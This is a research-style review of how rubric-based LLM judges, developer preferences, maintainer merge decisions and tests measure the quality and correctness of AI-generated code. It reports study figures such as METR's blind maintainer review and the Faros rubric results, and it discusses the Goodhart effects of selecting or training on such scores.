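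A larger experiment, presented at a software engineering conference in April 2026, compared human raters working alone with raters who received AI feedback based on the rubric. The researchers collected more than 2,400 ratings of code in Python, Java, JavaScript, Go and Swift, covering readability, modularity, style, understandability and effort. With the feedback, Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely sets of ratings rise and fall together, increased by as much as 0.19, in Python and Swift. The researchers attribute the increase to clearer guidelines and say that useful differences of opinion remained.

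That may be right, but every reported gain concerns how the ratings relate to one another, not their accuracy. Raters who read similar AI comments may converge on the AI's opinion. If the AI overlooks a false docstring, more of the raters will probably overlook it too, which would raise agreement and lower accuracy. The strong correlation between readability and understandability (0.85) could mean that the raters had become more coherent or that they had stopped telling the two apart.

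Planting faults in the code would help show whether the extra agreement among raters with AI feedback reflects better judgment. That would be the case if those raters caught the comment that wrongly says the retry function never waits longer than 60 seconds, and raters without the feedback missed it.

*Trace2Eval* first refined the wording of each score until human raters agreed, then fixed those scores as the reference. It then revised the judge's instructions over several rounds to match them. This order is safer because the judge can't influence the human raters, but the judge still needs testing on code from outside the tuning set.

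### What developers choose

Ratings usually come from people whom researchers have asked to grade, but preferences can come from developers who need the code. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* uses about 500 preferences from each of three settings. In completion, an editor extension shows two ways to continue the code and the developer inserts one. In editing, developers highlight code, ask for a change and pick between two results. In chat, visitors to the website Chatbot Arena compare two answers to a coding question.

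The study introduces a method called TRACE, which measures how often a judge picks what the developer picked and then looks for the qualities behind the differences. It covers 13 judges: seven general-purpose models, four models trained for judging, and two reward models, which only output a number. Each judge saw every pair in both orders. The table gives the best judge in each setting, counting only the pairs on which it made the same choice both times:

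| Setting | Best judge | Match with the developer, judge | Match with the developer, other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.1% | 83.3% |
| Editing | Skywork Critic 70B | 56.1% | 66.7% |
| Chat | Atla Selene 1 70B | 67.4% | 70.0% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the best judges were 6 to 18 points above chance. The last column shows that people can't fully predict another developer's choice either, so 100% isn't a realistic target. That column's figures have a margin of error of 13 to 17 points, because they come from the majority view of the study's annotators on only 30 pairs per setting.

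Atla Selene's chat score of 67.4% also overstates how well it judges, because it leaves out the pairs on which the model contradicted itself. Counting those pairs as misses lowers the score to 24.4%, so the model must have given a usable, consistent answer on only about a third of the pairs. Claude Sonnet 4's completion score falls much less, from 68.1% to 55.6%.

None of the judges in these results had a rubric. The prompts for completion and chat told them to consider factors such as relevance, accuracy and style. A good rubric might bring their judgments closer to the developers'.

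### How TRACE explains the differences

TRACE builds its own list of criteria for each setting. GPT-4o reads pairs of responses and describes how they differ. Separately, three engineers choose between the responses in 30 pairs and write down their reasons. An LLM merges these descriptions and reasons into ten criteria per setting, such as "explicitness and clarity" or "robustness and error handling".

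GPT-5.1 then compares the two responses in every pair on every item. It records 1 if response B does better, −1 if response A does, and 0 if they are equal. A logistic regression finds the weights that best predict the choices. Leaving out the constant term, the model is:

P(chooses B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = β₁s₁ + β₂s₂ + … + β₁₀s₁₀

sᵢ is the comparison on item i, and βᵢ is the weight of that item. TRACE fits the model once to the developers' choices and once to each judge's choices, then subtracts the developers' weight from the judge's. For example, GPT-5's weight on "code explanation and clarity" in chat was 0.355 higher than the developers'. Suppose two answers are equal in everything except that one explains its code better, and developers would pick that one half the time. GPT-5's odds are e^0.355, or about 1.43, times theirs, so it would pick the better-explained answer 59%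 of the time.

Three differences bear on code quality rubrics:

- **Length of explanation.** Four of the 13 judges gave significantly more weight than developers to explanations in chat. The paper describes this as a preference for longer ones. The item itself asks which answer explains the code more clearly and in more detail, so length is only part of it.
- **Clarity.** In completion, five judges gave clarity too little weight. GPT-5's weight was 0.5 lower than the developers', which means that if the clearer completion would win over 60% of developers, GPT-5 would pick it only 48% of the time. In editing the judges went both ways, since DeepSeek-R1 undervalued clarity and Skywork Critic overvalued it.
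- **Robustness.** The paper opens with an edit where the developer chose the less robust version, which had more comments, and the judge chose the more robust one. This is only an example. None of the significant gaps that the paper lists is for its items on error handling in completion and editing, so it offers little evidence that judges generally reward error handling more than developers do.

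Some of the 35 significant gaps that TRACE found between judges and developers are probably due to chance. It made 390 comparisons (13 judges on 30 items), and at the usual 5% threshold about 20 would be significant by chance alone. The test also treats the developers' weights as exact, although they are estimated from the same 500 choices. Pooling the judges leaves eight items significant, which is better evidence. However, every judge is compared with the same estimate of what developers want, so an error in that estimate would look like a fault that all the judges share.

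### Four maintainers and 296 patches

Merging a change is a bigger commitment than preferring one completion to another, because the maintainer has to deal with the code afterwards. METR's March 2026 study is the most careful attempt to measure merge decisions for AI code. Of its four maintainers, two work on scikit-learn, a machine learning library, one on Sphinx, a documentation generator, and one on pytest, a testing tool.

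Maintainers reviewed 296 patches that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 wrote for SWE-bench Verified tasks. METR removed leftover debugging files and uploaded each patch to a private copy of the project as it was when the issue was open. The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub as they normally would, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They accepted each patch or requested changes, gave their main reason for any request, and estimated how much progress the patch made towards something they could merge.

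METR asked reviewers to ignore missing tests, which favored the models. It counted patches that failed the benchmark's tests as rejected. To check that assumption, maintainers also reviewed 31 failing patches for 27 issues and found a valid fix among them for only one issue.

For a baseline, METR mixed in 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers accepted 68% of them. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model whose patches the maintainers accept on 34% of tasks scores 50%.

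After this adjustment, the models' test pass rate averaged 24.2 percentage points higher than their merge rate (standard error 2.7). Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass. The adjusted gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Since Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, the difference between them could come from the project or the reviewer.

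METR sorted the rejections into three main groups, which were poor code quality, damage to other code, and failure to fix the issue, in proportions that varied by model. Claude Opus 4 earned only slightly more merges than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it failed the tests less often and was rejected for code quality alone more often. Sonnet 4.5 improved on Opus 4 mostly in code quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

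The gap also changes estimates of how much work a model can do. Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% chance of success on tasks that take a person about 50 minutes when judged by the tests, but about 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers' decisions. METR warns that such estimates are unstable because SWE-bench Verified has few long tasks.

There is weak evidence that merge rates were rising more slowly than pass rates, by 9.6 points a year. The difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR includes only models that were the best of their time.

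METR acknowledges that its study covers one benchmark and one way of running the agents. The reviewers lacked the automatic checks they normally rely on, and they may have recognised some old human patches or guessed which patches a model had written. Each model also had a single attempt, whereas a human contributor would revise after review, so METR doesn't present the gap as a limit on what the models could do.

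### Whether reviewers disagree too much

Maintainers rejected a third of the human patches that their own projects had merged, which might cast doubt on using their decisions as a standard. METR accounts for this by using the acceptance rate for human patches as a baseline. Random strictness affects human and AI patches alike, so it can't explain why the AI patches did worse. METR's two averages imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and that maintainers accepted their patches on about 23%. Maintainers therefore accepted about four in ten of the AI patches that passed the tests, compared with nearly seven in ten human patches.

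The 68% baseline is uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. A rough 95% interval runs from 55% to 81%, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. The gap would remain at either end of the interval, at about 16 points with a 55% baseline and about 30 points with an 81% baseline.

Dividing by the baseline also assumes that maintainers sometimes reject good patches but never accept bad ones. Suppose they accept 68% of good patches and 10% of bad ones. If they accept 34% of a model's patches, the share x of good ones satisfies 0.68x + 0.10(1 − x) = 0.34, so x is about 41%, while dividing 34% by 68% gives 50%. The adjustment therefore probably makes the models look somewhat better than they were.

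Much of the disagreement seems to be about final details. The maintainers judged the human patches to be on average 90% of the way to being mergeable. METR repeated the analysis with the bar lowered to include any patch more than 80% of the way there, and the models' scores were again roughly half of what the tests suggested.

METR's reply holds for averages but not for a single verdict, because one maintainer might accept a patch that another would send back. Anyone who checks a rubric against maintainers should compare averages over many patches or get several reviews of each patch.

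### Real merge decisions as a standard

GitHub holds millions of past decisions about pull requests, and using them as the standard would be far cheaper than paying for reviews. The Mathlib benchmark from Xie and colleagues uses such decisions. On it, Codex with GPT-5.4 correctly identified 92% of the accepted versions but only 12% of the others. The average of the two is 52%, and random guessing would average 50%.

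Outside such a benchmark, merge decisions depend on more than the code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked reviewers how willing they would be to accept, without asking for more explanation, a change that had passed the automatic checks. For changes that reorganize code without altering its behavior, 146 respondents were less willing if an AI had written the change and 21 were more willing. This supports METR's decision to hide where each patch came from.

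Some maintainers reject AI contributions without reviewing them. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) examined pull requests that maintainers had marked as low-quality AI work. The maintainers closed most of these without comment, and in some cases the only reason was that the request looked AI-generated. In a data set of merge decisions, each of these closures would look like a judgment of the code.

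Acceptance is just as hard to interpret. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) found that projects merged 73.5% of the pull requests it studied, many of which added new Pylint warnings. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) found that acceptance was more likely in projects that merge most requests and for submitters with a good record. Requests that included test code had about half the odds of acceptance. A rubric tuned to match those decisions might lower a patch's score for including tests.

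### Since Claude Sonnet 4.5

The newest model in METR's study is Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and nobody appears to have repeated the blind review with models from late 2026. FrontierCode covers newer models. According to Cognition, maintainers wrote its criteria, but they don't review each patch, so its scores show whether a patch meets standards that a maintainer wrote in advance.

Miguel de Icaza (2026), who maintains the terminal emulator library SwiftTerm, writes in *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* that over the past year AI fixes went from wrong or superficial to "pretty much landing in the right ballpark". He estimates that about 80% of the project's pull requests now involve AI. This is much weaker evidence than a blind review, because he knows which requests involve AI and describes only one project, but it is still a reason not to apply METR's 24-point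 figure to current models.

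## Whether a high score shows that the code works

Suppose the task is to write a Python function that returns the median of a list of numbers, and a model submits this:

```python
def median(values):
    """Return the middle value of a list of numbers.

    For an even number of values, return the lower of the two middle ones.
    Raise ValueError if the list is empty.
    """
    if not values:
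        raise ValueError("median() needs at least one number")
    ordered = sorted(values)
    return ordered[(len(ordered) - 1) // 2]
```

The median function is short and does one job. Its docstring is accurate and covers the unusual cases, and it stops with a clear message if the list is empty. It meets any sensible criterion for structure, documentation or error handling. But it returns 2 for [1, 2, 3, 10] when the correct answer is 2.5, because the median of an even number of values is the average of the two middle ones.

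The submission is wrong only because the task asked for something else. The code itself has no faults, and Python's standard library has a function, `median_low`, that does the same thing. A grader who looks only at the code's own qualities never compares it with the task.

Validity is how well the evidence supports a particular interpretation of a score, so a score can be valid for one conclusion and not for another. Full marks for the median function are good evidence that it is easy to read but no evidence that it works. Reliability doesn't change this, because a judge could give the function full marks a hundred times in a row even if it didn't work.

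People who take a high score to mean that the code works rarely spell out the reasoning. It needs four premises:

1. The criteria cover what the code must do.
2. A judge can decide each criterion by reading.
3. The judge decides correctly.
4. Adding up the verdicts keeps decisive failures visible.

If all four conditions hold, a high score means the code works. A general rubric for structure, documentation and error handling fails the first condition because none of its criteria concern the task. Task-specific rubrics are more likely to show that code works because they include criteria about its behaviour.

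### How often rubric scores and tests disagree

The rubrics that Gerek and colleagues tested at Faros AI are task-specific, so they allow a fair check of whether a high score shows that the code works. Patches that passed the SWE-bench Verified tests scored 0.836 on average, and patches that failed scored 0.513. But 645 of the 3,606 failing patches (17.9%) scored at least as high as the average passing patch, and 289 of the 3,685 passing patches (7.8%) scored no higher than the average failing one.

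The 17.9% is the share of failing patches that score high. Someone looking at a high score needs to know the share of high-scoring patches that fail, and the published numbers put a limit on it. The median passing patch scored 0.885, so at least 1,843 passing patches reached 0.836. Failing patches therefore made up at most 645 of the 2,488 patches at that level, or about 26%, compared with about half of the whole pool. A high score was real evidence, though not proof, that a patch worked.

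A rubric without errors can still give a high score to a patch that fails its tests, because the patch can meet most of the task's requirements and miss one. Gerek and colleagues trace other disagreements to missing criteria, wrong verdicts and faulty tests, but they don't estimate how common each cause is.

In an audit by Raghavendra and colleagues, GPT-5 classed 54% of the failed criteria as useful for patches that passed the tests but scored low on the rubric, compared with 78% where the rubric and the tests agreed. GPT-5 judged the criteria against the hidden tests and the developers' fix, which may have made it too quick to dismiss criticisms of passing patches. The audit also left out patches that scored high but failed the tests, which are the ones that mislead people who treat a high score as proof that the code works.

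### Criteria that leave out what matters

One of the Faros tasks, from the astronomy library astropy, is to make two functions accept raw bytes as well as text. One patch made that change but also left a stray fragment, `**kwargs):`, in another file. The fragment is invalid Python, so the library crashed on import. The patch scored 0.943. The judge marked every criterion about runtime behaviour as met, because those criteria covered how the two functions handle bytes, not whether the changed files were valid Python.

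Adding "the code is valid Python" to every rubric would fix only the omission that somebody has already noticed, and so would running a syntax checker, which is easier and needs no LLM. Gerek and colleagues say that they can't tell how often their rubrics omit a requirement, because reviewing a rubric's criteria doesn't reveal missing ones. To find out, experts would have to list each task's requirements without seeing the rubric.

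A defender of general rubrics might answer that criteria needn't mention behaviour if clean code and working code tend to come from the same authors. The evidence for this is mixed. Sabra, Schmitt and Tyler (2025), in *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code*, had five models write Java code for 4,442 tasks and counted the issues that SonarQube reported. Sonar, where all three work, makes SonarQube. They ran tests on the tasks from two of their three sources. The table shows the pass rates with the issues counted in two ways:

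| Model | Tasks passed | Issues per task | Issues per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 77.0% | 1.63 | 19.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72.5% | 1.48 | 22.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.7% | 1.23 | 26.1 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 61.5% | 1.16 | 26.2 |
| OpenCoder-8B | 60.4% | 0.88 | 32.4 |

The models with higher pass rates had more SonarQube issues per task but fewer per line, because they wrote more code. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, wrote three times as much as OpenCoder-8B. Sabra and colleagues conclude that pass rates and quality have no direct correlation. With five models, it would be fairer to say that the relationship depends on whether issues are counted per task or per line. The weakest model had the fewest issues per task, so a short list of issues would have been a misleading sign that the code works.

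The study's best-known figure is that the models averaged 1.45 to 2.11 issues per passing task. This is the total number of issues in a model's programs, including the failing ones, divided by an estimate of how many programs passed. Working programs probably had plenty of issues, but the figure doesn't show how many.

Szych and Schwerk (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Code*, provide a more direct comparison. They had GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Opus 4 each write the same program three times, following 14 prompts. The program compares DNA from different species and draws their family tree. SonarQube gave all nine programs an A, its top rating, for security, reliability and maintainability, but only two ran without repairs. After the researchers fixed the errors that stopped the other seven from running, the nine programs each passed between zero and five of seven tests.

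Ten developers then reviewed one program from each model and chose the one they would rather work on:

| Program | SonarQube ratings | Tests passed | Developers who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | A, A, A | 2 of 7 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | A, A, A | 5 of 7 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 | A, A, A | 4 of 7 | 0 |

A rubric that matched the developers' preferences perfectly would have given the top score to the program that passed the fewest tests. The developers weren't necessarily wrong to prefer it, because Szych and Schwerk asked which code they would want to work on, and well-organised code with bugs can be a better starting point than messy code with fewer bugs.

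This is a small study, with one task and ten volunteers recruited through LinkedIn. The tests were also imperfect. Every program failed the same two of the seven, and Szych and Schwerk suspect that this was partly because of unclear prompts. Even so, nine programs received top ratings and most of them didn't run, which is evidence against reading SonarQube's "reliability" rating as a sign that a program works.

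### What a judge can decide by reading

Suppose someone corrects the median function so that it averages the two middle values, as the task asked. But the program that calls it reads its numbers from a text file and never converts them, so the function receives "9", "10" and "11" as text. Python sorts text alphabetically, which puts "10" and "11" before "9", so the function returns "11" as the median. A judge who sees only the patch can't detect this fault, because it depends on code elsewhere in the program.

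Gerek and colleagues accept this limit in their definition of the score. It estimates the share of a task's requirements, weighted by importance, that a patch meets, and it counts only requirements that someone could check from the issue and the patch. The definition excludes failures that appear only when the code runs, so a high score does not show that the code is free of them. Gerek and colleagues also list "a patch builds and runs" as not assessed in their summary of what the study validated.

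Still, a careful reader can tell a lot about whether code works. Working through [1, 2, 3, 10] by hand exposes the fault in the original median function, and anyone who knows Python would see that astropy's stray line is invalid. A judge with access to the whole project could also find the code that calls the function.

Some evidence suggests that missing context isn't the main problem. In a sample of cases where LLM judges had accepted broken functions, *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* attributes 32% of the errors to code that the judge couldn't see and 37% to bugs that it could see but missed. The overall results also stayed much the same when the researchers kept only functions that needed nothing beyond the language's standard library, so those judges would have made many mistakes even with the full context.

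One remedy is to run the code. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) describes an experiment in which six AI reviewers received the official test results for patches by a coding agent. Five then rejected fewer acceptable patches, and two judged every patch correctly. This is an upper limit on what running the code can add, because someone with reliable test results hardly needs a judge to say whether the code works. In another study the paper cites, simply telling two judges that all the tests had passed made no significant difference.

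### Whether the judge decides correctly

In the study of broken functions, eight models judged whether 2,686 Java and Python functions did what their descriptions asked. Language models had written most of the functions and people the rest, and tests supplied the right answers. GPT-4-turbo was the best judge:

| Language | Working functions accepted | Broken functions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Java | 72% | 50% |
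| Python | 46% | 35% |

If half of the functions work, a Java function that this judge accepts has a 0.72/(0.72 + 0.50) = 59% chance of working, and a Python function that it accepts has a 57% chance. Both are only slightly above the 50% chance for a function picked at random.

The researchers also planted small bugs in functions that GPT-4-turbo had correctly accepted, and it rejected at least 88% of the altered versions. However, it also rejected 21% of the Java functions and 36% of the Python functions when the researchers rewrote them without changing their behavior. The planted bugs seem to have been easier to spot than models' own mistakes, since GPT-4-turbo missed half of those in Java.

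GPT-4-turbo is an old model. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 judges, including several that reason at length before answering. Each judge saw one working and one broken answer to a programming task and had to pick the working one. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, choosing correctly 82% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. On the hardest code-writing problems it scored 62%. Those problems are hard partly by definition, because the paper sorted the pairs by how many strong judges got them right.

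Judges find it easier to choose between two answers than to grade one, and with a rubric they grade one at a time. When ten of the judges scored each answer separately on a scale from 1 to 5, the working answer and the broken one tied about half the time. A rubric with ten criteria would produce fewer ties, but the experiment shows that judges often see no difference between working and broken code.

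Judges have improved since 2025, but so have the models whose code they read, and better models make mistakes that are harder to see. In CodeJudgeBench, twelve judges averaged 79% on code by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 62% on code by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, found the same pattern in 35 submissions to SWE-bench Verified, all from one coding agent run with different models and settings. Among failing patches for the same task, judges that read the code without running it accepted patches from stronger setups more often. The same was true of eight setups of a second agent. A judge that a company checked against last year's coding model may therefore accept too much faulty code from this year's.

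Results from November 2026 show how current reviewers do on the hardest cases. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, collected 90 Django patches that passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. By the standard of a stronger set of tests, which the authors then rechecked by hand and with LLM agents, 55 were wrong. Three Claude models reviewed every patch at different effort settings. Unlike the judges above, they could explore the project, run code and write their own tests. The table shows how many of the 55 wrong patches they accepted:

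| Reviewer | Accepted at low effort | Accepted at high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% |

The reviewers seldom made the opposite mistake of rejecting a correct patch (27 of 315 reviews), so their objections were more useful than their approvals. Shen and colleagues also caution that for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the issue may not require the behaviour that the stronger test checks, so some of those approvals could be defensible. All the patches had already passed one set of tests, which made them unusually difficult, so the 45% is not a general error rate.

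It is fair to object that none of these judges used a rubric. A rubric splits one hard question into several smaller ones, and judges do better on those. In the benchmark by Peng and colleagues, GPT-5.4 reached a balanced accuracy of 89% on single criteria. But rubrics help least with the criteria that matter most for correctness. A judge can easily check that a patch "changes only one file", but to check that "an oversized year no longer causes a crash", it has to work out what the code does, which is as hard with a rubric as without one.

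Criteria of this kind also lay behind the Faros judge's inconsistent scores for the same one-line Django change.

### Decisive failures inside an average

Suppose the rubric for the median function has ten equally weighted criteria, and one of them is "averages the two middle values when the list has an even length". The task requires this, and a judge can check it by reading the code. If the judge correctly marks only this criterion as not met, the function still scores 0.9.

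The tidy patch beat a working one by 0.75 to 0.67 because code works only if it meets every essential requirement, while an average measures what share of the requirements it meets. Gerek and colleagues describe a score of 0.8 as an estimate that the patch meets 80% of the requirements by weight, and warn that it "is not a probability of passing tests". In their data, patches that passed the tests for the new behaviour but broke something else still averaged 0.684.

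A blocker would fix the median example by reducing the score to zero, provided the rubric writer knows which criteria are decisive and the judge gets them right. Suppose a rubric has six blockers and the judge is right about each one 95% of the time, independently. A patch that meets all six will pass only 0.95⁶ ≈ 74% of the time, so the rubric will reject about a quarter of working patches. FrontierCode limits this problem by using programs instead of a judge to check most of its blockers.

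Users can also read the individual verdicts. The list for the median function includes "averages the two middle values: not met", which is enough to show that the code is wrong. That information is lost only when someone reduces the list to a score of 0.9.

### When the tests are wrong

All the disagreement figures so far assume that test results are correct, but tests can be faulty. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious faults in the tests or task description for 59.4% of the tasks, or 82 of them. This rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited only tasks that o3 had trouble solving. But those 82 tasks mean that at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks are faulty.

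The two main faults were tests that were too narrow and tests that were too wide:

- **Too narrow (35.5% of the audited tasks).** The tests insist on details of one particular solution. In a task for Pylint, the tests import a helper function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions. A correct patch that uses any other name fails.
- **Too wide (18.8%).** The tests check things that the description leaves out. In a task for SymPy, the developers' change fixed three problems with one function. The description covers one of them, and the tests cover all three.

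Faults like these can make a sound rubric look wrong. In one Django task from the Faros study, a form field for dates crashes if someone enters an enormous year. Thirteen of the fifteen systems extended the existing error handler to catch the crash, so that the field returns the invalid date as text, as it already did for other bad input. The test requires the text "0-0-0", which isn't in the issue, so all thirteen patches failed. Nine of them scored 1.0 on the rubric and the other four scored 0.909. All thirteen are among the 645 failing patches with high scores, though the rubric was arguably right about each of them.

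Tests can also let bad patches through. In another Django task, the goal was to stop a table's default sort order from affecting how a database query groups its results. One patch also removed the effect of a sort order that the programmer had explicitly requested. The tests didn't check for that, so the patch passed. The rubric had a criterion about explicit sorting, which the judge marked as not met, and the patch scored 0.083. It deserved a low score, but most of the lost points came from other criteria, some of which required the developers' own method or were judged harshly.

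Missed faults of this kind seem to be common. Shen and colleagues found that the stronger tests reject 18.6% of the 14,446 patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified. Some of those tests demand too much, so the true share of bad patches is probably lower. The study of GPT-4-turbo found that a function could pass the tests for 26 of 210 Java problems by doing nothing or returning a fixed value. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* found similar gaps in SWE-Bench Pro. In 9.4% of the tasks, its human reviewers identified the main fault as tests that let incomplete fixes pass. Its AI agents found that fault in 4.1%.

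Test errors can therefore make the rubrics in the Faros study look worse or better than they are. A high score counts as a mistake when a test rejects a good patch, and as a success when a test accepts a bad one, even though the rubric and the test are both wrong in the second case. It is unclear which effect is larger.

Tests are still better evidence than rubric scores that code works. Even a poor test shows that the code ran and what it did with at least one input, while a judge's verdict shows neither, as the astropy patch illustrates. Faults in tests are also easier to correct, because anyone can rerun the test, see the failure and decide whether the task required what the test checks.

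### The inference that survives

If two patches address the same task and a judge grades them with the same task-specific rubric, the one with the clearly higher score is more likely to work. In the Faros study, the passing patch scored higher than the failing one about five times in six. This holds only for rubrics with criteria about the code's behaviour, and there is no comparable evidence for scores based on structure, documentation and error handling alone.

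The chance that a high-scoring patch works depends on how often patches work overall. Suppose 60% of working patches and 18% of broken ones reach a given high score, roughly in line with the Faros results. If half of all patches work, then 77% of the high scorers do. If the tasks are harder and only one patch in five works, then only 45% of the high scorers do.

The share of high-scoring patches that work also falls as the coding model improves, if its broken patches become harder to recognise. Suppose half of all patches still work, but half of the broken ones get a high score instead of 18%. Then only 55% of the high-scoring patches work, compared with 50% of all patches. In the Faros study, the strongest system's passing patches scored on average only 0.062 higher than its failing ones, so this case may be closer to what users of current models face.

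Running even a few checks before grading can remove obvious failures. A syntax checker would have caught the astropy patch, and a single test with an even-length list would have caught the median function. The rubric then has to compare only the patches that passed. Any remaining faults will tend to be subtle, and a high score is weaker evidence against subtle faults than against obvious ones.

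## What happens when scores are used to select or train

In the study by Gerek and colleagues at Faros AI, about 18% of the patches that failed their tests got a high rubric score. That is a modest risk for someone checking a single patch, but a much bigger one for someone who asks a model for many patches and keeps the highest scorer, because this favors patches that the rubric mistakenly scores high. If ten of the patches are broken, and each independently has an 18% chance of a high score, there is an 86% chance that at least one of them will get a high score (1 − 0.82¹⁰).

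This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. Training goes further than selection because it changes what the model writes, while selection only chooses among programs the model already writes. For example, the criterion "has error handling" gives the same credit to a configuration loader that hides every failure and to one that catches only the missing file. Selection can keep the bad loader if the model writes one, but training on the criterion makes both kinds more common.

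### Choosing among sixteen patches

Raghavendra and colleagues tested selection with Scale AI's rubrics. Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, a small open coding model, wrote 16 patches for each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and the rubric score decided which one to keep. The team repeated this with the weaker Qwen3-32B and compared the rubric with other ways of choosing. The table shows the share of tasks solved:

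| How the patch was chosen | Qwen3-Coder | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 39.6% | 22.6% |
| Most similar to the other 15 patches | 47.6% | 33.2% |
| Best on tests that an agent wrote | 49.0% | 33.6% |
| Most similar to a patch that an agent wrote | 49.6% | 35.0% |
| LLM judge's estimate that the patch is correct | 50.2% | 37.1% |
| Rubric score | 54.2% | 40.6% |
| Perfect choice, using the hidden tests | 65.6% | 51.4% |

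With Qwen3-Coder, 328 of the 500 tasks had at least one working patch. The rubric picked a working patch for 271 of them and gave a broken patch the top score in the other 57. Random choice would have picked a working patch for about 198, so the rubric closed a little over half of the gap between random and perfect choice.

The rubric's lead over the plain LLM judge is less certain. It comes to 20 tasks, and the 2.2-point margin the paper gives for the 54.2% is only one standard error. But both methods chose from the same patches, which reduces the noise, and the rubric also led with Qwen3-32B, so the advantage is probably real but could be smaller than four points.

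More careful grading did little to close the gap to perfect selection. Raising the reasoning effort of the judge, GPT-5, from low to high increased the share of tasks solved from 54.2% to 55.0%. Which model wrote the rubric mattered more. With rubrics written by Qwen3-32B, the share was only about 43%, not far above random selection. A judge that only reads probably can't close the whole gap. Combining the rubric with the agent's tests worked better than using either alone.

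Some of the gap may also come from the hidden tests, which define "perfect" here. In one task for the plotting library matplotlib, saving a figure with an inset (a small chart inside a larger one) caused a crash. One patch stopped the crash by returning a box of zero size for the inset. It passed the hidden tests, but it lost points on the rubric because the saved figure no longer made room for the inset. If selection by rubric score had kept a different patch that failed the tests, the table would show this only as a rubric mistake.

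### Ten techniques at equal compute

The 57 missed tasks come from one selection method. Kadam's paper covers many more, because it adds a new experiment to its review. Only 70 of the 628 studies it reviewed measured any quality other than the one their technique was meant to improve. The rest can't show whether, for example, a gain in security made the code harder to read.

Kadam ran ten techniques on Claude Opus 5.5, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and two versions of Google's open Gemma 4, though the three techniques that involve training could be used only on the Gemma models. One of the ten, best-of-n sampling, is the baseline. It discards any program that fails the example tests in the prompt and keeps the one with the fewest analyser warnings, weighted by importance. Kadam compared every other technique that uses several model calls with best-of-n sampling given the same number of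 calls.

With a single call, the analyser found 4.0 to 7.1 more maintainability issues per 1,000 lines when the model was told to write high-quality code, depending on the model. The programs were also 9% to 14% longer, so issues per program rose too. LLM judges rated the code almost the same with and without the instruction. With four calls, the instruction appeared to help because the ranker picked the cleanest of four programs, but picking the best of four without the instruction gave even better results.

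The analyser loop shows most directly what happens when a technique aims at a score. It passes warnings from three analysers back to the model and keeps a revision only if it has fewer warnings and still passes the example tests. The table compares a single attempt, best-of-four and the loop with the same number of calls. Issues are per 1,000 lines, and the judge's scale runs from 1 to 5:

| Model | Issues: single | Issues: best-of-four | Issues: loop | Judge: single | Judge: best-of-four | Judge: loop |
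|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.4 | 15.3 | 7.8 | 4.30 | 4.73 | 4.53 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 29.2 | 21.8 | 11.3 | 3.55 | 3.92 | 3.75 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 26.5 | 19.2 | 10.2 | 3.74 | 4.48 | 3.94 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 28.9 | 20.7 | 10.8 | 3.96 | 4.27 | 3.84 |

The loop left roughly half as many issues as best-of-four, but the judge rated its code lower than best-of-four's on all four models. The judge still rated the loop's code higher than a single attempt on three of the four. The loop used its calls to remove warnings that had little effect on the judge's ratings. Human raters also put the loop slightly below best-of-four, but by less than the margin of error.

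Aiming at the analyser also seemed to cost correctness, depending on the benchmark. HumanEval+ is an old set of short functions with extra tests, and the newer tasks come from programming contests held after July 1, 2026, when no model could have seen them:

| Model | HumanEval+: single | HumanEval+: loop | New contests: single | New contests: loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96.4% | 90.2% | 69.8% | 72.2% |
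| gpt-oss-120b | 81.3% | 84.9% | 21.9% | 22.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 96.1% | 86.1% | 27.7% | 28.5% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 89.2% | 84.1% | 23.0% | 22.3% |

None of the ten techniques changed the result on the new contests by more than the margin of error of about six points. Kadam offers two explanations for the losses on HumanEval+, but the data aren't enough to tell them apart. The models may have seen the answers in training, in which case a revision can only move them away from a remembered solution, or a model that starts at 96% may have little room to improve. Losses also occur on new benchmarks. With the loop, Opus 5.5 fell from 75.2% to 66.2% on DeepSWE, a set of new tasks in real codebases.

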